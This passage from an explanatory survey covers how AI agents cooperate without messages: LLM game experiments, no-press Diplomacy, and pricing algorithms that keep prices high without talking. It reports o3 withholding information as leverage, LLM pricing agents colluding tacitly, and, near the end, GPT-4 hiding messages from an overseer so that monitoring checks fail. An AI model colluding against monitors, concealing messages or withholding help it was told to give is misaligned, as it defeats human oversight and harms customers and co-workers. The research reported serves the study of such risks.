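Without Qwen and Granite, messages would have reduced switching by about 11 percentage points instead of 45. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 separate comparisons, including all 48 for Qwen and Granite. Of the 48 comparisons for Falcon and Gemma, play became steadier in 23, became less steady in five and showed no clear change in 20. In all five cases where play became less steady, the prompt described the game as a social or team matter.

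Steadier play also meant more cooperation and higher payoffs:

| Game | Chose A: silent → messages | Both chose A: silent → messages | Points per round: silent → messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 58.6% → 82.1% | 42.2% → 72.3% | 2.34 → 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | 61.6% → 84.4% | 48.3% → 75.3% | 2.25 → 2.81 |
| Stag hunt | 70.6% → 89.1% | 55.9% → 82.5% | 3.38 → 4.37 |
| Harmony | 70.5% → 89.9% | 57.5% → 83.4% | 3.40 → 4.43 |

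These averages again combine models that behaved very differently. In the stag hunt, Qwen chose A 48% of the time without messages and 92% with them. Falcon already chose A 87% of the time without messages, and adding them didn't raise that rate (86%).

Message content explains only part of the effect. Lorè and colleagues took decisions from the games with messages, changed only the latest message, and recalculated how likely each model was to choose A. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. But a few irrelevant sentences, starting with "The sky is blue," lowered it by 7.4 points. When the prompt presented the same sentences as a message from the partner, expected switching rose by 8.2 points.

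So extra text of any kind can steady Qwen, and comparing games with and without messages partly measures that effect. For Granite, deleting the latest message made almost no difference. The large effect on its games probably built up through earlier messages and moves.

### One word in a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested larger models in a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing.

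Hunting stag succeeds only if all three other players hunt stag too. If each of them does so independently with probability *p*, hunting stag earns 10*p*³ on average, while hunting hare always earns 3. A player should therefore hunt stag only if *p* is at least about 67%.

In some groups, all four agents ran different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Other groups had two pairs of related models. In half of the conditions, each agent could broadcast a single word before choosing:

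| Group | Cooperation in silence | Cooperation with one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 100% |

The word was usually "stag," which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

The silent groups of four different models failed differently from Qwen's pairs in Harmony. They settled on the worse equilibrium and stayed there. This was not necessarily poor strategy, because the agents had no reason to expect anything better from one another.

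Madmoun and Lahlou think related models did better because they share habits from similar training. That is plausible, but a group of two pairs contains only two kinds of model, so some of these groups may have done better because they left out the most cautious one.

The prompts also differed in more than whether agents could send messages. The silent agents were asked to consider "the risk of coordination failure," while those with messages were asked to choose a word that would help them coordinate. Some of the jump from 0% to 96.7% may come from that hint. Madmoun and Lahlou call the three-round stag hunt a pilot study and don't report how many games they ran, though they ran 30 trials per condition in their main experiment.

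Talking helped less in the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiply and divide equally. Players can then spend one token to take three away from another player.

| Pot multiplied by | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
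| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the lower multiplier, messages raised contributions but cut payoffs by almost a third. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. At the higher multiplier, players get back one token for each token they contribute (4.0 divided by four players), so contributors lose nothing and the game is no longer a dilemma. The payoff of 480 is puzzling, because full contributions for ten rounds should earn each player 800 tokens before any punishment.

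Madmoun and Lahlou repeated this easier version with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, and cooperation rose from 0% to 100%. They didn't repeat the stag hunt with those models.

The main experiment shows how easily text can change what agents expect from one another. Agents first played shorter games and received written lessons about them, many of which said that cooperation tends to collapse. In the ten-round public goods game that followed, they earned 27.4% less than agents without this preparation. Agents that received bland advice in place of the lessons earned more than the unprepared ones.

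### Matching and differing

Copies of the same model tend to reason alike, which gives them an advantage when they can't exchange messages. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far this gets them in games with one round and no messages, where agents can't take turns or learn from their partners. They told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model.

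The scores compare the players' combined payoff *a* with the worst symmetric equilibrium *N*, the best possible outcome *O* and the worst possible outcome *W*.

- if *a* is at least *N*: score = (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*)
- if *a* is below *N*: score = (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*)

In one version of Battle of the Sexes, one player gets 3 points and the other gets 2 if they choose the same venue, and both get nothing if they choose different venues. If both randomize as the mixed equilibrium requires, they average 1.2 points each, or 2.4 in total, which scores 0. Choosing the same venue gives a total of 5 and scores 1, while choosing different venues scores −1.

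Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 to 1.00 in four of them, and 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the Battle of the Sexes.

The 11 smaller open models were much less consistent. Many did well when both players gained by choosing the same action. But when the players had to choose different actions, several scored below −0.5, near the worst possible score. Two copies that think alike are more likely to choose the same action, even when they need to choose different ones. Size didn't predict success among these models.

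Larger groups were harder still. Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six copies into two teams. With three actions to choose from, most of the open models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. The two stronger models were left out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied whether different models find the same option obvious. They gave models questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players simply pick an option under one instruction, and under another they earn points only if they choose the same option as a partner.

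The researchers calculated the chance that two randomly chosen players match and multiplied it by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and with five options, perfect agreement scores 5. These are the Nottingham results:

| Players | Just picking | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The Llama models matched one another more often than people did. But they matched almost as often when they weren't trying to, so most of their success came from having similar preferences. People had varied preferences and set them aside when they needed to match. A model that relies on similarity will do worse with a partner that isn't similar. When Aharon and colleagues mixed Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, people clearly outperformed them on the Nottingham questions.

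Some of the failures are easy to understand. When choosing among five times of the week, people trying to match each other's answers overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979, the only prime. Both years stand out, but for different reasons, and an agent has to know which reason its partner has in mind.

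Telling the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham raised the scores and led nearly all the models to choose Saturday night. It didn't help with every question.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. The lists were shuffled, so the first option varied from run to run.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players silently assign each of several discs to one of them. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. When GPT-oss-20B played against recorded human choices, it averaged 28.5 points and the people averaged 18.8. The larger GPT-oss-120B cooperated better in this game. It also averaged 28.5, but the people averaged 32.0 because the two sides disagreed about fewer discs.

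### Language models in no-press Diplomacy

A language model may fail at Diplomacy for reasons unrelated to coordination. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) included a minimal single-player version, which only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o won. The researchers stopped the other models' games after 20 game years. If a model can't win without opponents, its losses against six of them are weak evidence of how well it coordinates without messages.

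*Democratizing Diplomacy* describes how much such weaknesses depend on the prompt. General-purpose models initially ordered units to hold far too often. Rewriting the instructions to encourage attacks cut Mistral-Small's share of hold orders from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, another small model, won nine out of ten games as France with the new prompt and three out of ten with the old one. These games allowed messages, but a change this large could easily hide the effect of a message channel if the prompts also differed between games with and without messages.

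The same researchers ran one comparison without messages, between OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2, the two strongest models in their benchmark. In the benchmark, each model plays 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, and its score combines how long it survives, its supply centers and a bonus for winning early. o3 led by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points with them (p = 0.79).

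The researchers had noticed that other players liked o3 better than Kimi-K2, and they suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. The results don't establish this. The lead grew by about 2.5 points, but the p-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.8 points for that change, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose these two models because they had already seen something odd about the pair.

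*DipLLM* shows that training can fix poor strategy. The agent reads a written description of the board and, like DipNet, chooses orders for one unit at a time. Its training data came from games played by DipNet, and piKL, the search method that stays close to human play, estimated the value of each set of orders. The language model learned to imitate these orders, with more weight given to those with higher estimated values.

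DipLLM outperformed Cicero in a silent-play comparison where no agent used search. It needed about 1.5% as much training data, although the researchers estimated Cicero's data from the number of processors it used. Since DipLLM learned from DipNet and piKL, it presumably picked up some human conventions. Its success therefore doesn't show that a language model can work out from general knowledge how to coordinate.

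### Muting one player, and withholding free help

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a conquest game based on Risk, in which four players each have a secret goal of controlling two regions. A player can open one private negotiation per turn, and agreements are not binding. The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.2.

When O'Neill and colleagues barred one agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%, or from 36 to 20 wins in 162 games (p = 0.013). Its three rivals kept talking to one another, so the drop, as with Kramár's negotiators, measures the disadvantage of being left out. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test a game in which all four players were silent.

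The muted agent could still signal in one way, by placing troops on an opponent's territory to strengthen it. Only the two players involved see this, so the signal is private, unlike a support order in Diplomacy. Muting every player would be a good test of whether language models can build alliances this way.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) has a useful method for finding out why agents fail, although it has no silent condition. Ten copies of a model complete tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Asking for information and sending it cost nothing, and every agent has instructions to maximize the group's total revenue.

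Some models still withheld information. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. In one version a program made all the necessary requests, so agents mainly had to answer them. In another, a program answered every request, so agents only had to ask and submit their tasks. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a share of what perfect play achieves, averaged over five runs:

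| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when a program answered all its requests, so its poor performance was mostly due to incompetence. OpenAI's o3 was competent but unhelpful. In 39.3% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and a small bonus for sharing nearly tripled its output.

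The result for o3-mini is less clear. It answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game, so it did not generally refuse to help. It may have been unable to handle the larger number of requests that the program produced.

Without messages, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini might have looked equally uncooperative. A message channel would not have helped o3 much, as it already had one and used it to bargain.

### Telling the causes apart

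A similar trick could separate the three explanations for failure in silence. Researchers could replace the partner with a simple program that makes the same move every round, and tell the agent what that move is. They could also compare how the agent does with a copy of itself and with a different model:

| Test without messages | Poor strategy | No shared convention | Unstable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
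| The partner always makes the same, known move | The agent settles on a bad reply | The agent finds the best reply | The agent keeps switching |
| A copy replaces a different model | Little improvement | The players match more often | Little improvement |

To measure what messages add, researchers would then need to run the same pairs with a real message channel and with irrelevant text of the same length, keeping the rest of the prompt identical.

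None of the experiments above does all of this. Harmony comes close to the first test, because A is the best reply whatever the partner does. Qwen and Granite kept switching anyway, while Gemma chose A 93% of the time and Falcon 86%. Unstable choice was a real problem for two of the small models and a minor one for the others. But Lorè and colleagues paired every model with its own copy, so their results can't show how often different models would lack a common convention.

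The 63.8% switching rate is probably weak evidence about stronger models, because it varied so much among four models of similar size. Lorè and colleagues limit their conclusions to small models and ten-round games. Poor strategy also seems to be a shrinking problem, since Gemini 3.5 Flash played most of the two-player games perfectly and fine-tuning made a language model good at silent Diplomacy.

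There is less reason to expect that greater ability will solve the problem of conventions, because two excellent players can still choose different answers, such as 1979 and 2000. Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-oss agree on an obvious answer, and more capable models weren't reliably better at the cat-and-dog game.

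## Pricing algorithms that exchange no messages

When competing companies cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more, so competition law restricts what competitors may say to each other about prices. This puts them in much the same position as players in a no-press game, because they can see each other's prices but aren't supposed to discuss them. Economists have tested whether pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

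### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two companies. Each sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to make. In every period both companies set a price at the same time, and customers buy one of the products or neither. A company that charges *p*₁ while its competitor charges *p*₂ sells

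*q*₁ = e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

and earns (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁. If the companies met only once, they would both charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. With just these two prices to choose from, they would earn the following, with company A's profit first:

| | B charges 1.92 | B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.92** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
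| **A charges 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the full simulation, the programs could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92.

Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. It keeps a table that estimates how much each price will earn, now and later, in each situation. The programs remember only the last pair of prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, a program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

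new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

The 0.95 means a program values each period 95% as much as the one before. In this market, the threat of permanent retaliation could sustain monopoly prices even if that figure were only about 40%.

The programs choose prices at random at first. They gradually do this less often, and otherwise charge the price with the highest estimate. A run ends when neither program has changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, and they cannot exchange messages.

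Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 if the companies earn what they would in the one-period equilibrium and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. Over 1,000 runs the average was 0.85, or a profit of about 0.320 per company. The programs did worse with more competitors or less patience:

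| Version of the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two companies | 85% |
| Three companies | 64% |
| Four companies | 56% |
| Two companies that value each period 35% as much as the one before | 16% |

Programs that couldn't remember past prices also ended up charging close to the competitive price, as one would expect if the high prices depended on retaliation.

### Forcing a price cut

To test directly for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled on their prices. They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. After that, both programs followed their learned strategies.

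If both companies were charging 1.78 and one program cut its price, the other typically lowered its own by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program that cut first lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

After a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment but would be odd if prices were just drifting back to where they had been.

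Like the copies of DORA in Diplomacy, each pair of programs had developed its own convention for cooperating. When the researchers paired programs from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs then learned to cooperate again in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite as well.

### Retaliation or incomplete learning

Two programs could also charge high prices because neither has learned that it would earn more by undercutting the other. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, studied programs that buy and sell a storable good, using battery operations as the example. They showed that the programs, which quickly appeared to collude, could do so because of too little exploration rather than great sophistication.

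Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* that whether high prices are genuine or spurious collusion depends on how the programs explore. Collusion is genuine if retaliation sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs are just missing a chance to earn more. The researchers tested both in a market where the product costs sellers 1 and customers will pay up to 2.

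Some programs began with estimates of earnings that were far too high for every price. Whatever price such a program tried, it earned less than estimated, so it lowered the estimate for that price and tried another. These programs settled on high prices even when they had no memory and so couldn't retaliate, which makes the collusion spurious.

Programs that explored at random and had no memory nearly always settled on a price of about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When they had memory and gave enough weight to future profits, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished forced price cuts. Calvano and colleagues conclude that their original programs were genuinely colluding.

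The newest challenge comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs in the original market, stopped all further learning and repeated the forced price cut. It was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as before. But several other tests suggest that the programs hadn't learned to deter cheating in general:

- When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually responded by cutting its own, just as it did after a price cut.
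- In 89% of pairs, the programs returned to the same price or cycle of prices from every one of the 225 situations. They would therefore have returned to it after any disturbance, whatever had caused it.
- Facing a scripted opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it and then charged a low one forever, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods.
- The best possible plan against a partner's fixed strategy would have raised a program's profits by 17.5% on average.

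The first of these results is the weakest objection. A strategy can punish every departure from an agreed price, including increases, and still support cooperation. Calvano and colleagues made this point in 2023 about an earlier version of the finding, though they admitted it was puzzling that programs would learn such a rule by trial and error.

The 17.5% is more damaging. If a program could gain that much by changing its strategy, its partner's retaliation made a one-period price cut unprofitable but wasn't enough to protect the high price. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that in about half of their runs, both programs were playing a best response at the prices they had settled on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one of their 1,024 pairs. They think the earlier test considered only one departure at a time, while theirs allowed a long series of them.

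Their main programs also trained for a fixed period rather than until their strategies were stable. The possible gain fell to 10.4% in five more pairs trained under the original stopping rule. Five pairs are too few to say how much of the disagreement comes from training.

Customers pay high prices whether the programs collude or only seem to. The difference matters more for predicting what would happen if a company replaced its program with a better one. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in simulations that some more sophisticated programs exploit ones that only seem to collude, so progress in AI might sometimes lower prices.

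But simpler methods can produce high prices too. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies companies that estimate demand with a flawed model and then choose the price that looks best. They can end up charging more than the competitive price without threatening or punishing anyone.

Experiments with Q-learning are also open to a practical objection. At the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, add that the competitors in these experiments use the same program and settings and start at the same moment. Real companies would probably need an explicit agreement to arrange that.

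### German gas stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of these changes came around the time the software was spreading.

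A station might buy pricing software because its local market is changing, and that change could affect its profits even without the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since headquarters are less likely to be reacting to one local competitor.

A 2020 working paper by Assad and the same colleagues gives these estimates, which may differ from those in the published article:

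| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Stations with competitors, after adopting | +9% |
| Stations without competitors, after adopting | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

If two stations each earned 10 cents a liter, a 28% increase would bring this to 12.8 cents. If the software simply predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. It didn't, which suggests that it weakened competition.

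The data can't show how the programs kept prices high. The researchers inferred from prices which stations had adopted the programs, and didn't see the programs' instructions or calculations. Two programs could have learned to retaliate, failed to discover that they should undercut each other, or followed a rule written to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues note that field studies like this one typically can't identify the mechanism. Price data also can't rule out private conversations between station owners, so this study is weaker evidence about silent cooperation than the simulations are.

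### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice periods. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 periods. Each copy received both companies' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Neither was given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a program.

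Every agent was told to maximize long-run profit. One version of the instructions also included a direction to avoid actions that undermine profitability, while another included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each version, the agents charged more than the competitive price. With the first version, their profits were close to a monopolist's.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with other instructions and with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The profit gains here are calculated from the average profits they report:

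| Model and instructions | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 55% |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | 1.79 | 43% |

Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits barely changed the results, although impatience should make cooperation harder. GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did in the other two rows but earned less. If both companies had always charged 1.79, their profit gain would have been 89%, so GPT-5.2's prices must have varied considerably between companies, periods or runs.

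To test whether the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the GPT-4 games and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding one. Over 3,024 such changes, the agents' next prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. The agents' written plans affected their prices, but only slightly. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

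The agents also responded to each other's prices. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, a competitor's cut of 0.10 predicted that an agent would cut its own price by about 0.01 in the next period. This is consistent with mild retaliation, but it is a correlation from ordinary play, not a response to a forced price cut.

When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. One agent had been told that lower prices increase sales, and it undercut the other and earned higher profits. A company might therefore do better with instructions that encourage competition, at least if its competitor's instructions stay the same.

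Language models may also cooperate by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell. Without being told to, each concentrated on different products from the others.

### High prices without an agreement

If two companies' programs raise prices together without communicating, it isn't clear that anyone has broken the law. According to *Too Noisy to Collude?* (2025), suspicious price patterns don't establish liability in the United States without evidence of explicit communication. Courts can infer an agreement from indirect evidence, without the messages themselves, but matching prices alone aren't enough. In the paper's example, authorities didn't penalize landlords just for using RealPage's software to set rents. They acted only after investigators found evidence that landlords had directly discussed how to set it up.

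However, companies can't simply blame their software. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was talking about whether companies understand their pricing technology, and he doesn't say in the quoted remarks that high prices are illegal without an agreement.

The experiments show that removing messages doesn't by itself prevent cooperation, or at least prices as high as cooperation would produce. They don't show that restrictions on talking are useless, because none compares the same programs with and without messages. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, in which language models that could communicate did so to collude.

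Regulators can also examine programs in ways they can't examine people. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would also pair it with programs it hadn't trained with. In their experiment, this cut a price index from 0.67 to 0.13, where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. But breaking up such a pair in a real market might lower prices only temporarily, since Calvano's programs learned to cooperate with their new partners.

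## Why researchers impose the restriction

Competing companies have legal reasons not to discuss prices, but researchers often prevent their agents from talking by choice. Two research agendas help explain what they hope to learn. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists four capabilities that help agents cooperate: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. A no-press rule restricts communication, so agents have to rely more on understanding. They can still communicate through their actions, and the paper mentions no-press Diplomacy, Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked as games where this is possible.

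*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways multi-agent systems can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. A lack of communication can cause the first two problems, but competition authorities hope it will help prevent collusion.

### Learning the game before the language

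Paquette and colleagues chose silent Diplomacy so they could first build an agent that had learned how the game works and leave natural language for later. Anthony and colleagues call better no-press play a prerequisite for studying the game's mixed motives (its combination of shared and conflicting interests). Researchers can't use an agent to study how its interests affect cooperation if it can't pursue those interests competently. For example, if an agent playing France ignores Germany because it hasn't mastered support orders, researchers can't learn anything about alliances from its behavior.

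This argument assumes that agents need similar tactical skill with or without talking, and that learning tactics and language together makes their mistakes harder to trace. The second assumption is easy to believe. Cicero, Meta's negotiating agent, sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. In their paper on Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that if a message doesn't fit the position, the other player may ask for an explanation, which can lead to more mistakes, or may choose a different ally. Language models also tend to imitate their own earlier messages, so one incoherent message makes another more likely.

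Researchers can move from silence to English in stages. DAIDE, a framework for Diplomacy programs, has 14 levels of formal language, numbered from 0 to 130. A program at level 0 is silent, while one at level 20 can propose peace, alliances and orders.

No-press Diplomacy also filled a gap by giving machine-learning researchers a game with mixed motives that they could study without first getting agents to use language. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to estimate how often papers cited different kinds of games. When machine-learning papers cited work on multiple agents, about 10% to 15% of those citations went to games of pure conflict, such as chess, compared with 2% for economics papers.

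But a silent agent may not learn the part of Diplomacy that matters. Wongkamjan and colleagues titled one section of their paper "Diplomacy without Communication is not Diplomacy." In the full game, a player has to persuade others to help with its plans, and may later have to betray an ally without revealing its intentions. A silent agent can mislead its neighbors with its orders, but it gets no practice at persuading anyone with words.

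Cicero's design is the best answer to this objection. Its planner came largely from research on the silent game and tells the language model which orders to write about, so the language model doesn't have to work out for itself which moves are legal or wise. Experts rated messages from three versions of the model in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the language model | Messages that fit the position | Messages that fit the plan | High-quality messages |
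|---|---|---|---|
| Neither position nor plan | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Position | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Position and plan | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Better planning can improve an agent's messages as well as its moves. But Cicero was only about half as persuasive with people as people were with one another. Silent play seems to teach an agent to evaluate plans without teaching it to persuade others to join them.

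The argument was stronger in 2020, when Anthony and colleagues wrote that programs were far weaker than people even without messages. SearchBot reached a human level in no-press Diplomacy later that year. Language models now learn language before strategy. The models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* could already write fluent messages, but at first they ordered their units to hold far too often. Turning off messages no longer saves researchers the work of teaching an agent language, though it can still help them find out whether its strategy is weak.

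### Judging agents by their moves

An agent that can send messages can sound cooperative without giving anything up. If researchers remove the messages, they have to judge the agent by its orders, which are public and precise, and which each use up a unit's turn.

When agents can send messages, anyone who wants to know whether an agent keeps its promises must first work out what it promised, which is difficult. Of the 8,878 messages and sentences that Wongkamjan and colleagues had labeled by hand, 4,412 expressed no intention to make a move, and only 598 contained complete information about one. The others left something out, such as the type of unit, its location or what exactly the player was agreeing to.

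Even a clear promise can be hard to classify as honest or deceptive. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark instead, to defend itself against France, and doesn't tell England. They count this as deception because England may have relied on the agreement, but Germany may have meant to keep it at the time.

Without messages, players can see from the orders that Italy supported Trieste, but they still have to interpret the support. Paquette and colleagues tested a version of DipNet that received no information about the board. It gave 12.1% of its supports to other powers, more than any of their other agents, but only 0.62% of those supports were needed, compared with about 10% for the full version. Judging the agents only by how often they supported other powers would therefore make the one with the least information about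 the position look the most cooperative.

Scores can also mislead. DipNet's rating barely changed after self-play, although it gave fewer supports that were needed. BRBot scored well by taking advantage of its neighbors.

Researchers can learn more from silent play by intervening in it, as economists did when they forced a pricing program to cut its price. Suppose Austria's fleet in Trieste attacks Venice, bounces and stays where it was. In a second version of the same turn, the fleet supports Venice instead. If nobody else's orders change, the units end up in the same places in both versions, and only the record of Austria's behavior differs. Researchers could then have an agent playing Italy choose its next orders many times in each version. If it supports Trieste equally often in both, it isn't returning a favor. The test would work only with agents that take earlier orders into account,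 as DipNet does.

### Meeting without a shared language

Some agents will meet partners they can't talk to, or can't talk to in time. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether self-driving cars of different brands could communicate well enough to travel safely in a close convoy. They also describe autonomous cars that performed well among other autonomous cars but struggled with assertive human drivers, who might, for example, inch forward at an intersection. Inching forward is an action signal because it both moves the car and shows others that the driver wants to go.

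Hammond and colleagues tested conflicting driving conventions in simulation. They trained one GPT-3.5 model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. A separate model described each scene to them. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in two.

Either rule would have worked if both drivers had followed it. The failures show that two agents can each learn a sensible convention and do much worse together because their conventions conflict. The researchers deliberately gave the models incompatible rules, so the failure rate doesn't indicate how often real cars would clash.

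Hammond and colleagues also describe a real case from 2011, in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million.

An obvious objection to the restriction is that many agents can now talk. Two cars could settle which way to pull over with a single word. Hammond and colleagues largely accept this. When agents have the same goal, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because nobody gains by lying. They expect fewer failures to come from an inability to communicate as language models improve.

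But in some situations, agents still won't be able to talk to each other. Hammond and colleagues mention split-second decisions, communication that costs too much, delays and privacy constraints. Dafoe and colleagues give an extreme example of delay. A signal takes between three and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA's rover has to find its own way around obstacles because engineers can't steer it directly.

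A message channel also helps only if the agents realize they have something to discuss. A car that has only learned to pull over to the right has no obvious reason to ask which way others go. Even if they do talk, agents with different tools may use the same words for different actions.

This is a good reason to test agents without messages if they will have to work under such conditions. It is a weaker reason to use Diplomacy, which resembles those conditions less than simulated traffic does. Diplomacy players have plenty of time to write messages and stay silent only because the rules require it.

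### Cooperation without an agreement

Researchers sometimes worry that agents will cooperate too well. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they don't. If agents can collude tacitly, banning messages won't stop them. Researchers can test for this by studying agents that have no way to send messages.

Hammond and colleagues apply this concern to AI safety as well as to markets. Many proposals for making AI safe use one system to check or challenge another, and these may fail if the two systems learn to work together. Monitoring their messages may not be enough. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid messages in innocent-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and both models are now old. If two agents still cooperate when they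 can't exchange any text, hidden messages in text can't be the reason.

However, agents can cooperate without messages even when they aren't responding to each other. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause can also make agents' decisions correlated. Two copies of a language model might both keep prices high because they learned the same habits in training. To distinguish this from retaliation, researchers need further tests, such as changing one agent's behavior or pairing it with an unfamiliar agent.

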